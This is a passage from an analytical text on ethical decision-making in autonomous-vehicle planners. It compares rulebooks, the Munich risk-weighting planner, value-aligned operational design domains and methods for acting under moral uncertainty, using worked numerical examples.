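The order of priority can be partial, so one rule may outrank another, two rules may share a rank, or their order may be left open. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule on which x scores worse than y, x scores better on some higher-ranked rule. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) describes this as compensation, in which an improvement on a more important rule makes up for a worse violation of a less important one.

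### Three ways past a parked van

In an example simplified from Censi and colleagues, a parked van blocks part of the lane. The blockage rule scores 1 if the car gets stuck behind the van. The lane-keeping rule measures how many metres the car strays over the line, and the clearance rule measures how far the gap to the van falls short of one metre. The blockage rule outranks the other two, which are not ranked relative to each other.

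| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Squeezing past scores worse than waiting on clearance but better on blockage, which outranks clearance, so it is the better trajectory. Crossing the line is better than waiting for the same reason. Compared with crossing the line, squeezing past scores worse on clearance and no better on any rule above clearance. Crossing the line scores worse on lane keeping and no better on any rule above that. Neither trajectory is at least as good as the other, so the rulebook does not rank one above the other.

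Censi and colleagues tried two rankings of clearance and lane keeping in the planner for nuTonomy's test car, a Renault Zoe. The planned path crossed the lane line when clearance ranked higher, but stayed in the lane and passed closer to the obstacle when lane keeping did.

Leaving two rules unranked does not make the trajectories equally good. Suppose the car can pass with a shortfall of 0.5 metres instead of 0.6. The new path is better than the old one, but it is still neither better nor worse than crossing the line. Options that are "on a par" in Ruth Chang's sense behave this way, so a rulebook can represent a hard choice without setting an arbitrary rate at which one violation offsets the other.

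The car still has to take one path. Censi and colleagues expect developers to settle the open cases until the order is complete, and describe the gaps as freedom over details that nobody cares about. That description fits some gaps, but the order of clearance and lane keeping matters if the van's driver may be about to open the door. The top rule also needs scrutiny, because if the stationary vehicle were a school bus, this rulebook would send the car past it unless a rule about stop arms ranked above blockage.

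Censi and colleagues prove that a rulebook keeps all its existing strict preferences when someone ranks two unranked rules, merges rules of equal rank into one score, or adds a new rule below all the others. A government could therefore publish a short rulebook and let each company add its own rules below it. nuTonomy's code had about 15 rules. The team estimated that it would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals", to cover all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore.

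### Ranking fault above harm

In one of nuTonomy's experiments, changing how the planner ranked collisions determined whether the car swerved. The team made the planner register two oncoming vehicles about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h), one driving the wrong way in the car's own lane and the other in the opposite lane. When one rule covered all collisions, the planner swerved towards the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake. When the team gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

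Chris Gerdes would probably approve, since he thinks a car should not swerve into someone who is obeying the rules. But the ranking would be the same however much faster the second impact was. Censi and colleagues also made the collision unavoidable by limiting braking to 3.5 m/s². Braking immediately at the 7 m/s² that Uber's software allowed would have stopped the car in about 6.4 metres. The vehicles would have moved about 1.4 metres closer in that time, leaving a gap of about four metres. Harder braking could therefore have prevented the two crashes the planner ranked, or made them much milder.

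### The Munich planner

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner from the Technical University of Munich that distributes risk among road users. The planner generates many candidate trajectories and estimates the risk each one poses to each person. It then sorts the candidates into four levels of validity, scores those in the highest level available and follows the one with the best score. It replans ten times a second, and each plan covers the next two seconds.

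Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm:

R = p × H.

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm covers only personal injury and is scored from 0 to 1 as the chance of a serious injury, which Geisslinger and colleagues estimated from US crash records. Harm depends mainly on how much a collision would change a person's speed, which depends on the masses involved. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 95% of the closing speed and the car's by about 5%. The model has a separate curve for people not enclosed in a vehicle, and leaves out age, gender and other personal characteristics.

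A trajectory is valid if its risk stays under a cap. If at least one trajectory is valid, the planner weighs risk against comfort and progress. Otherwise, it considers only risk.

The risk cost combines four terms. The examples in the table show why the planner does not rely on any one of the first three alone. They come from a later doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024).

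| Term | How the planner calculates it | What it would choose on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk, T | The average of everyone's risk | A 50% chance of the greatest harm to one person, over a 50% chance of harm of 0.6 to each of two |
| Equality, E | The average difference between pairs of risks | Certain and greatest harm to two people, over a 10% chance of harm of 0.1 to one |
| Worst-off, M | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, rescaled to suit the other terms | Certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to two people, over a 50% chance of the greatest harm to each |
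| Responsibility, S | The sum of each person's risk times that person's share of responsibility, r | Not used alone |

With n road users and weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the full cost is

w₁T + w₂E + w₃M − (w₁/n)S.

The minus sign means that the planner gives less weight to the risk to people who helped create the danger. Since T is the sum of all the risks divided by n, the first and last terms together equal w₁/n times the sum of (1 − r)R. If a person's r is 0.5, their risk counts half as much in the total. Geisslinger keeps r below 1 so that everyone's risk still counts.

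Under this term, the risk to a person who crossed the road where Elaine Herzberg did could count for less than the risk to someone on a crosswalk. Geisslinger argues that people should be able to rely on each other to follow traffic rules, and that pedestrians might otherwise step out on purpose, knowing the car will stop. Drivers also always carry a little responsibility because their vehicles are heavy and fast. The weakness is that the car may misjudge who is responsible. For example, a driver who swerves to avoid something hidden from the car's sensors may look reckless. Geisslinger concedes this and leaves the values of r for future research.

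### Changing one weight

Geisslinger and colleagues gave the first three principles equal weight in their initial simulations and left the final weights to a future social consensus. For the thesis, Geisslinger ran an online survey in which people chose between pairs of abstract risks to two strangers. The average weights from the 247 usable responses were about 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off.

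A scene from the thesis shows the effect of a weight. A car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right has to choose a position in its lane. The numbers below are invented and leave out the truck driver.

| | Nearer the cyclist | Nearer the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 2% × 0.5 = 0.010 | 1.2% × 0.5 = 0.006 |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 3% × 0.2 = 0.006 |
| Total-risk term, T | 0.005 | 0.006 |
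| Equality term, E | 0.010 | 0 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The greatest possible harm is the same on both paths, so the worst-off term makes no difference. Nobody is at fault, and for simplicity r is 0 for both people. The weight on total risk is 1, and the weight on equality is w. The weighted sum is then 0.005 + 0.010w for driving nearer the cyclist and 0.006 for driving nearer the truck.

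| Weight on equality, w | Cost nearer the cyclist | Cost nearer the truck | Chosen path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0060 | Nearer the cyclist |
| 0.05 | 0.0055 | 0.0060 | Nearer the cyclist |
| 0.1 | 0.0060 | 0.0060 | Tie |
| 0.22 (survey average) | 0.0072 | 0.0060 | Nearer the truck |

The harm estimates matter just as much. If the harm to the passenger from hitting the truck is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the passenger's risk rises to 0.009, T on that path becomes 0.0075 and E becomes 0.003. The car now switches paths at w = 0.36, so with the survey's weights, an error of 0.1 in one harm estimate is enough to move it back towards the cyclist, even though the respondents preferred sharing the risk.

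Errors of that size are plausible. The Munich risk model accounts for uncertainty about where other people will go, but not for the chance that the car has missed or misclassified them. Geisslinger also notes that some predictions extend past the edge of the road, which makes collisions look less likely than they are. A later team that used the same prediction network found that it often predicted physically impossible movements with too much confidence. Setting weights to two decimal places adds little when the risk estimates they multiply are this rough.

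Supporters of the method can fairly reply that every planner depends on such estimates, and that this one at least makes them explicit. An engineer can correct a harm curve without changing the weights.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Pedestrians and cyclists faced clearly lower calculated risks with the ethical planner than with the selfish one. The harm they suffered in simulated crashes was similar with both, which the team attributes partly to the small number of crashes.

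In the thesis, a repeat of the comparison using the survey's weights showed a clearer difference. The table shows the total harm from all simulated crashes. The figures for people in other vehicles are Geisslinger's totals for everyone outside the car minus the figures for pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | Own car | Pedestrians and cyclists | People in other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
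| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Considering risk at all made by far the biggest difference, since even the selfish planner nearly halved total harm. The survey weights cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half compared with the selfish planner. About two-thirds of the added harm fell on people in other vehicles (1.07, against 0.51 for the automated car), although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm to the automated car.

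Minimising total risk alone produced less harm overall than the combination of principles, and almost the same harm to pedestrians and cyclists. The worst-off principle, which received about a third of the survey's weight, did badly when used alone, even for the vulnerable people it might seem to favour. It ignores probability, so the planner may accept a more likely crash to avoid a remote chance of one that is slightly more severe.

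The cap had a larger effect on total harm than the choice between selfish and survey weights. A cap of one in 100,000 reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. Tightening the cap to one in a million raised it to 12.73, probably because the simulated traffic did not react to the car, so a car that slowed down or stopped could be hit from behind. Geisslinger also could not test the responsibility term because the traffic did not react.

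Another example in the thesis sets a numerical limit for the "fully maintained" safety that Suryana and colleagues required for overtaking a cyclist. An automated car follows a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. The planner overtakes if there is no cap on risk, but stays behind if the cap is one in ten million. However, a plan that looks two seconds ahead covers only half of the four-second overtaking manoeuvre calculated earlier for the cyclist, so it may miss the oncoming car that matters most. Geisslinger found that a one-second horizon was too short to assess the risk properly.

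Geisslinger had not tested the planner in a real vehicle when the thesis was written, but intended to add the planner's ethical functions to EDGAR, the university's modified Volkswagen van. nuTonomy used rulebooks on its cars, but Censi and colleagues published planned paths rather than a safety record.

### Whose view of the risk?

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that the Munich planner assesses risk only from the automated car's point of view. The planner may set exactly when the car will pull in front of another vehicle, but the other driver, who has the car in a blind spot, does not know this. A manoeuvre that is safe by the planner's calculation may then be dangerous for someone who cannot predict it.

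Their planner therefore makes two estimates of each possible collision, one using the car's uncertainty about the other road user and one using that road user's likely uncertainty about the car. An "egoistic" version minimises the first estimate, an "altruistic" version the second, and a "collective" version the average of the two. In one merging scenario, the collective version sped up into a narrow gap when the other drivers could easily predict its movements, but slowed down and took a larger gap when they could not.

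Across 683 CommonRoad scenarios, the collective version accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for the car than the egoistic one, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The car made almost as much progress, and at T-junctions, which made up most of the scenarios, it covered about 52 metres on average with either version. The altruistic version had the worst overall results, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently protecting anyone else better.

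These percentages describe the planner's own risk scores, not crashes or injuries. The simulated road users again did not react to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues set other people's uncertainty by hand because models for estimating it are still immature. Giving the two estimates equal weight is also a moral choice, although it looks like a neutral default.

Tolksdorf and colleagues say that the Munich planner ignores differences between road users in both uncertainty and severity. They seem right about uncertainty but wrong about severity, because the Munich harm model estimates very different harm for a pedestrian and a car in the same collision.

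Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich team's use of ethical principles in an earlier reply, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the dispute as one about principles that are taken out of context and may directly oppose each other in some scenarios. Geisslinger did find scenarios in which trajectories favoured by different principles were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. But conflict alone is a weak objection to a planner whose weights exist to resolve it. The complaint about context is harder to answer. The philosopher John Rawls proposed the worst-off principle for the basic institutions of a society, and it is not obvious that it suits a choice a car makes ten times a second.

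### Claims instead of totals

In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) propose Ethical Valence Theory, which holds that every road user has a moral claim on the car's behaviour. The claim is stronger the more severely a collision would injure that person, so a pedestrian will often have a stronger claim than a passenger. Each person also has a "valence", which adjusts for the kind of road user they are. A designer could use it, for example, to give passengers some priority, on the grounds that people expect their own car to protect them.

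Ethical Valence Theory differs from a risk total mainly in that it does not add claims together. Suppose a car must cause either harm of 0.1 to each of ten bus passengers or harm of 0.8 to one cyclist. The ten small harms sum to 1.0, so a planner that minimised total harm would hit the cyclist. Under Ethical Valence Theory, the cyclist has the strongest single claim, so the car should protect the cyclist unless the valences give the passengers priority. The theory also suits the Cruise crash, where the woman under the car should have taken priority over any number of mildly delayed drivers.

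Refusing to add claims together is a problem when the claims are equally strong. If a car must hit either one pedestrian or two, with the same injuries to each, the strength of the claims gives it no reason to spare the two. Evans and colleagues also say that the car should satisfy as many claims as possible, which would favour the two but seems to reintroduce counting. They designed the theory mainly for unavoidable collisions, so it is less useful for deciding how long a car should hold up traffic for a small reduction in risk.

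Valences are the most contentious part, because they could in principle reflect age or profession. Evans and colleagues do not settle the criteria, but note that Germany's ethics commission rules out distinctions by personal features, which would leave little more than categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian". The car applies the moral principle its designers chose and does not work out whether it is the right one.

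### Strict ranking against weighted sums

Geisslinger's scooter example also shows the usual weakness of a weighted sum, which is that enough lost progress can outweigh the danger. Without a cap, the planner accepts more risk the further the car falls below its target speed, even though passing the scooter is no safer than before.

Strict ranking has the opposite fault, because it lets a tiny gain on a higher-ranked rule justify a large violation of a lower-ranked one. In the parked van example, if clearance ranks above lane keeping and the car can pass within its lane with a gap of 99 centimetres, one short of the required metre, it will move 60 centimetres into the other lane to gain that one centimetre. Lower-ranked rules only break ties, and exact ties are rare when the scores are precise measurements, so these rules hardly ever affect the outcome.

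Wongpiromsarn, who also worked on the original rulebooks, addresses this problem in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) by giving each rule a threshold and counting only the risk above it. All trajectories below the threshold are equally acceptable under that rule, so the planner can use the next rule down to choose between them. With a threshold of five centimetres, the 99-centimetre gap is acceptable and the car stays in its lane.

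This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A shortfall of six centimetres still counts as a one-centimetre violation, which again outranks crossing the line by any distance. The threshold therefore has to reflect a judgement about how large a shortfall in clearance justifies crossing the line. A driver or a regulator can answer that question more easily than they can say how many centimetres over the line should equal one centimetre of clearance.

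The same paper extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes, since the 2019 version could compare outcomes only once they were fully known. For example, a car that slows near a crosswalk may make a pedestrian more likely to step out, so each trajectory has a range of possible outcomes. Designers choose how to reduce that range to one number for each rule, and the choice can reverse a decision. Suppose harm is scored from 0 to 1, and one trajectory has a 1% chance of causing harm of 1 and otherwise causes none, while another is certain to cause harm of 0.02. The first has the lower average harm, 0.01 against 0.02. If designers instead average only the worst 10% of outcomes, the first scores 0.1 and the second still scores 0.02, so the second is better.

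In practice, the two designs have moved closer together. The Munich cap works like a strict rule placed above a weighted sum, and Wongpiromsarn's thresholds let lower priorities count in a strict ranking. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats weighted sums and strict rankings as special cases: a weighted sum corresponds to rules of equal rank, and a strict ranking to a complete order. A designer can rank human safety first and still weigh comfort against punctuality further down. Ranking makes most sense where people would refuse a trade-off for any ordinary benefit, and weights where they make such trade-offs every day. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) is among the recent work that tries to make ranked planning fast enough for driving. Some planners also reorder values depending on the context.

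### Who sets the order?

In both designs, someone still has to choose the values. Censi and colleagues treat only the top ranking of human safety as settled. They write that "it should not be up to engineers" to make the important choices about safety and liability, and they want national or global rules to settle these after public debate. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book in which Paulo and Kirchmair likewise insist that "we the people" have to decide whom self-driving cars save.

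About 80% of the respondents to Geisslinger's survey were men, and most were young and German. Their answers varied widely, and Geisslinger acknowledges that the average is a compromise rather than a consensus. It might be better to ask people which settings they could accept, even if they would prefer others.

The survey also left out the trade-off that matters most in everyday driving, which is how much risk to accept for the sake of speed (L against D in the threshold formula). It asked respondents how to divide risk, or L, between people. Geisslinger set the weights between risk and progress by experiment, as part of a baseline planner, and chose the caps as examples.

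Writing priorities down at least lets other people take part. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could specify a rulebook for judging a car's behaviour after the fact, and that companies could add risk measures to the same rules and use them in planning. The rules can compare trajectories from any source, including a neural network, so a company could use them without giving up learned driving. If a regulator had ranked "stay stopped for a school bus" above "clear the way", Waymo's engineers could have checked the August 2025 release against that order before deploying it.

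## Systems that hand over when values conflict

A rulebook and the Munich planner's weights both fix the ranking of values before the car sets off. Some researchers would rather leave part of the ranking open and have the car hand over the decision when values conflict. Waymo's cars already send remote staff questions about facts, such as whether a school bus has its signals on. The proposals below extend these questions to values, such as whether arriving on time matters more than saving energy.

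### Punctuality against energy

An ordinary operational design domain records where a car can drive safely. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) adds value priorities to create a value-aligned operational design domain (VODD). One part ranks the goals that the car may trade off against each other without asking. Goals on the same level count as incomparable. The other part sets conditions for entering the domain, staying in it and leaving it, each with a confidence level that the software must reach. The exit conditions also specify who takes over, such as the driver or a remote operator.

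In the worked example, a car on a highway has three goals on the same level: cutting emissions, saving time and helping traffic flow. The driver has accepted a trip up to 20% longer. If the software predicts with 85% confidence that the trip will exceed this limit, it asks the driver. If it predicts with 70% confidence that the car must leave the highway within 30 seconds, it hands control to the driver.

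In their article for AIhub, the same researchers describe a conflict between punctuality and saving energy. Suppose the car has 100 km of highway ahead. At 120 km/h the trip takes 50 minutes, and at 100 km/h it takes an hour, which uses up the 20% exactly. Air resistance grows with the square of speed, so the slower trip needs about 31% less energy to overcome it.

| Context | Ranking | What the car does |
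|---|---|---|
| Important meeting | Punctuality above energy | Drives at 120 km/h if it would otherwise be late |
| Leisure trip or delivery | Energy above punctuality | Drives at 100 km/h, and asks before going slower |
| Neither clearly matters more | Incomparable | Chooses a speed between 100 and 120 km/h, or asks the passenger or fleet manager |

The last row shows a gap in the proposal, because incomparable goals do not by themselves lead to a handover in the highway example. The car trades them off using "situational judgement" and tells the driver only when the trip is likely to run more than 20% over. Until then the planner must still pick a speed, so some weight or rule inside it ranks the supposedly incomparable goals. Rakow and colleagues suggest that the car could refine the order later, for example by learning from user feedback.

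The confidence levels also contain value judgements. By the threshold formula, asking only at 85% weights a needless question almost six times as heavily as an excessive delay the driver was never asked about. That is defensible, because a car that kept interrupting would be tiresome. Handing over control only at 70% is harder to defend, because it weights a needless handover more than twice as heavily as a missed one, which could leave the driver unprepared at a highway exit. The numbers are only illustrations, but a real VODD would need similar ones.

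### Finding conflicts before the car drives

Most of the proposal concerns design rather than driving. Rakow and colleagues define a conflict as a situation in which, given what an agent believes, none of its options is clearly best for its goals. Two drivers approaching a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends are in conflict if each wants to go first. If one has already decided to wait, the conflict exists only in the other driver's beliefs, and better information removes it.

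They propose that engineers look for such conflicts while writing requirements, and give the example of cyclists who feel intimidated when cars pass too closely.

1. The engineers make rough assumptions about what people value, here by giving cyclists' comfort little weight.
2. They build a simple model of the car and the cyclist, with each one's goals, beliefs and possible actions.
3. They use simulation, or a systematic search of the situations the model can reach, to find legal overtakes that still cause discomfort.
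4. They show these scenes to cyclists in different light and on different road surfaces. The cyclists may mention things the model lacks, such as spray from a wet road.
5. They revise the model and repeat the search.

Engineers can then remove the conflict by improving the car's beliefs (teaching it to recognise signs of discomfort), restricting its behaviour (disabling close overtakes), or relaxing its goal of a short trip. After any of these changes, the car may no longer need to weigh comfort against travel time, or to ask anyone about it.

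Rakow and colleagues also want to reuse the scenarios as tests. A car that meets the invented 30-second limit on standing in a traffic lane could still fail a scenario where a fire engine is waiting behind it.

The search finds conflicts only between parties included in the model, so a team that left out fire crews would miss this conflict. Complaints after release can fill some gaps, provided the car has logged the relevant data. If it recorded only distance and speed, engineers could not explain a complaint about spray.

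It is also unclear how to test whether a car upholds a value that it may sometimes sacrifice. Rakow and colleagues suggest patterns, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. A car could satisfy that pattern by saving energy only where doing so does not slow it down. They acknowledge that a precise definition is still missing.

### Preferences that change during operation

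Engineers write a VODD before the car drives, but Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that some preferences should stay open to change while a system operates. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. More frequent flights produce better data but disturb wildlife and intrude on people's privacy, and the acceptable balance may vary with the season or the neighbourhood.

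They define ethical uncertainty by its three sources: designers cannot fully observe what people expect, those expectations depend on context, and people differ in their expectations and interpret them differently. Completing the specification reduces ordinary uncertainty about requirements, but ethical uncertainty can remain even when a requirement is explicit, because it has no single correct interpretation. For example, people can understand "Respect residents' privacy" and still disagree about how high the drone should fly.

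Designers should therefore write ethical meta-requirements, which specify how the system acquires, represents, updates and enforces preferences rather than the preferences themselves. A hypothetical one for the drone might let residents set its minimum height over their homes anywhere between 60 and 120 metres, allow one change a day, and have the drone reject any request that breaks aviation rules. Autili and colleagues call the fixed limits "hard ethics", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term for what law and safety require, and the choices within those limits "soft ethics".

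Meta-requirements still depend on value judgements. Someone has to choose the 60 and the 120, decide who counts as a resident, and settle what happens when neighbours disagree. Autili and colleagues want the system to negotiate between the people affected, but they leave open how to represent those who do not take part and how to stop people from manipulating the updates. Residents of an organised street could, for example, push the drone over a less organised one. Autili and colleagues present the paper as a research agenda, not a solution.

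### Combining moral views by formula

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* surveys more exact methods that philosophers have developed for acting under moral uncertainty. The simplest is to follow the moral theory one finds most credible and ignore the rest. Another method, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, is to score each action by how strongly each theory supports it, multiply each score by one's confidence in that theory (its credence), and choose the action with the highest total. Other methods treat the theories as voters or as parties to a negotiation.

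These methods can give different answers in the case of the van that hides half a crosswalk. Suppose designers give 60% credence to the view that everyone's risk should be balanced against everyone's delay, and 40% to the view that it is wrong to endanger people without their consent. The scores below are invented.

| Option | Balancing view (60%) | Consent view (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness | With consent scores divided by 10 | With consent scores divided by 100 |
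|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 | **6** |
| Slow down | 7 | 60 | 28.2 | **6.6** | 4.4 |
| Stop and wait | 0 | 100 | **40** | 4 | 0.4 |

Following the most credible view, or a majority vote weighted by credence, means keeping speed, while maximising expected choiceworthiness means stopping. That last result depends on how one view's points convert into the other's, and neither view sets a conversion rate. The last two columns change only the size of the consent view's points, keeping its ranking and relative gaps, yet the best option moves from stopping to slowing down to keeping speed. Some philosophers think no common scale exists. Others take as the unit something that both views value equally, such as a given amount of welfare, but this works only for views that overlap.

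Bargaining does not require a common scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, start from a "disagreement point", the outcome if bargaining fails. For each option, they raise each view's gain over that point to the power of the view's credence, then multiply the results. If the disagreement point is the worst available score on each view, slowing down scores 7^0.6 × 60^0.4, or about 16.5, and the other two options score zero.

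A problem with bargaining is that moral views do not really negotiate, so no fact determines the disagreement point. If the car keeps its speed when there is no agreement, no alternative is as good on the balancing view, so bargaining selects keeping speed. If the car stops when there is no agreement, bargaining selects stopping, so the default determines the outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of expected choiceworthiness in their draft, but they leave the question open in the published paper.

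Expected choiceworthiness has another weakness, which philosophers call fanaticism. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot that can either save one collapsed person it can see or enter a closed room where there is an even chance that four people are trapped. A utilitarian theory with 99% credence scores the closed room −1 and the visible person −2. A theory with 1% credence, under which abandoning the visible person is a grave violation, scores the same options −10,000 and −1,000. The credence-weighted totals are about −101 and −12, so the robot saves the visible person because of a theory with only 1% credence. Szabo and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the credence is. Choosing by the credence-weighted median score prevents it, but then any theory with more than half the credence always determines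 the choice, however much is at stake under the others.

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained simulated agents to use such methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In one, an agent could let a trolley hit a group of people, divert it towards two others, or push a large man into its path. Pushing the man scored best on utilitarian grounds, doing nothing scored best under a duty not to cause harm, and diverting the trolley was the compromise between them.

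With one method, each theory had a budget of votes to spend strategically, and apart from minor artefacts the agent never chose the compromise. Another method, variance voting, rescaled each theory's scores to the same spread before weighting them by credence. With this method, the agent chose the compromise when the credences were similar. However, in a related scene, adding a "doomsday" option that neither theory would ever choose changed some of the agent's other decisions.

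That flaw would matter in a car because planners routinely generate many poor trajectories along with the good ones, and the result could depend on which poor ones they include. For the van, variance voting selects slowing down. If the planner also considers speeding up, which scores −100 on both views, the spreads change and variance voting selects stopping.

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) proposes adjusting the credence in each moral theory to the situation. Rules are quick to apply, while forecasting consequences takes time and computing power, so a robot with little time to decide should give less weight to theories that depend on forecasts. This suits driving, but it risks confusing factual uncertainty with moral uncertainty. An unreliable forecast is a factual problem, and caring less about consequences because of it resembles fixing the stuck car in Thornton's simulation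 by shrinking the penalty for not yielding. The adjustment can also rank an action above one that is better according to every theory.

Some philosophers, including Weatherson and Harman, deny that moral uncertainty affects what a person ought to do. Those who disagree face a regress, since anyone unsure which moral theory is right may also be unsure how to combine them. A car company cannot wait for philosophers to settle this, but it could still use the methods to sort decisions during design. If they all recommend the same action on any reasonable scale, the choice does not depend on the theory. If they recommend different actions, as they do for the van, the decision is one for engineers to escalate.

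### The passenger as judge

The nearest person is often the wrong one to ask when values conflict. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) simulated a car behind a slow cyclist. A supervisor program scored the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 on behalf of each of three people: a policymaker, the cyclist and the driver. If any score fell below 0.7, the car planned a new path. Without the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist for the whole trip and arrived after 35 seconds. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car crossed into the opposite lane, overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds.

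The driver's impatience therefore triggered a manoeuvre that would put oncoming traffic at risk. The settings made this easy, because after ten seconds of close following, each further second lowered the driver's score by the same proportion as each metre over the centre line lowered the policymaker's. Suryana and colleagues say that these settings are adjustable and that the trigger signals a conflict but doesn't resolve it. But if one person's score can make the car replan, that person has some power over everyone else on the road.

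Passengers and fleet managers also have a stake in a VODD. A late passenger has reason to rank time above energy, and a manager who pays for the energy has reason to do the opposite. Neither represents the drivers behind the vehicle. Passengers can reasonably decide how much of their own time to give up, but not how much risk other people should bear.

### What testers can check

Engineers can test a fixed ranking of values in thousands of scenarios before release. If someone can reorder the values later, each added value multiplies the number of rankings to test. There are 13 ways to rank three values if ties are allowed, and 541 ways to rank five. A system that also learns preferences from feedback may reach settings that no one tested.

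With the fixed outer limits proposed by Autili and colleagues, engineers could show that a separate check blocks any unsafe action, whatever the ranking, instead of testing all 541 rankings for every hazard. The check would also have to cover indirect effects. For example, driving at 70 km/h to save energy may be legal on a highway and still cause dangerous overtaking behind the car. VODDs are easier to verify than open negotiation because engineers write the rankings in advance, but Rakow and colleagues have not worked out how to safely update a whole network of them as rules change.

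### How long the car can wait

Rakow and colleagues include a component that estimates the last moment at which an answer would still be useful and prepares a fallback in case none arrives. Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h could leave the highway at a junction 2 km ahead for a slower but more economical road. It will reach the junction in 60 seconds. If it needs 15 seconds to change lanes and slow down, the passenger has 45 seconds to answer. Reading a 40-word explanation takes about ten seconds, so there is time to ask.

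In the opening example of AIhub's article, a dog runs into the road and the car must hit it, swerve towards an oncoming car or steer into a barrier. If the dog appears 12 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, the car reaches it in 0.9 seconds, which is too short for anyone to read a question about what the car should do, let alone answer it.

| Choice | Time to decide | Who bears most of the consequences | Who should settle it |
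|---|---|---|---|
| What to do about a dog 12 metres ahead at 50 km/h | Under a second | The dog, passengers and oncoming drivers | Designers, in advance |
| How much to slow for a hidden crosswalk 40 metres ahead at 50 km/h | About half a second, if the car is to brake gently | Pedestrians | Designers and regulators, in advance |
| Whether to cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist | As long as the car can stay behind | The cyclist and oncoming drivers | Legislators and designers, in advance |
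| Whether to leave the highway for a more economical road | About 45 seconds | The passenger and whoever pays for the energy | The passenger, during the trip |
| Whether punctuality or energy matters more today | Until departure, or longer | The passenger and whoever pays for the energy | The passenger or fleet manager, before the trip |

The cyclist's case shows that a system should not hand over a choice just because there is time to do so. The car could wait minutes for the passenger's opinion, but the passenger would be deciding about other people's safety.

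A driver who is handed a decision must also be ready to make it. According to one of the propositions accompanying Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, operators feel responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, a car comfortable enough to sleep in is poorly suited to consulting its passengers. A passenger who is asked about the junction may not wake within 45 seconds. If the car then stays on the highway, its designers have ranked punctuality above saving energy for any passenger who is asleep.

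## What the law fixes and what it leaves to engineers

Legislators have settled a few of the choices that a car has no time to hand over to a person, or that a passenger has no right to make. Some legal provisions are hard rules, such as bans. Others are open standards, with words like "appropriate" that somebody has to interpret. Where the law doesn't cover a choice, the company decides.

### The German ethics commission

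In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 people to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, led the group, which included a philosopher, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules.

Its firmest rules concern unavoidable crashes. A car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender or physical condition is "strictly prohibited".

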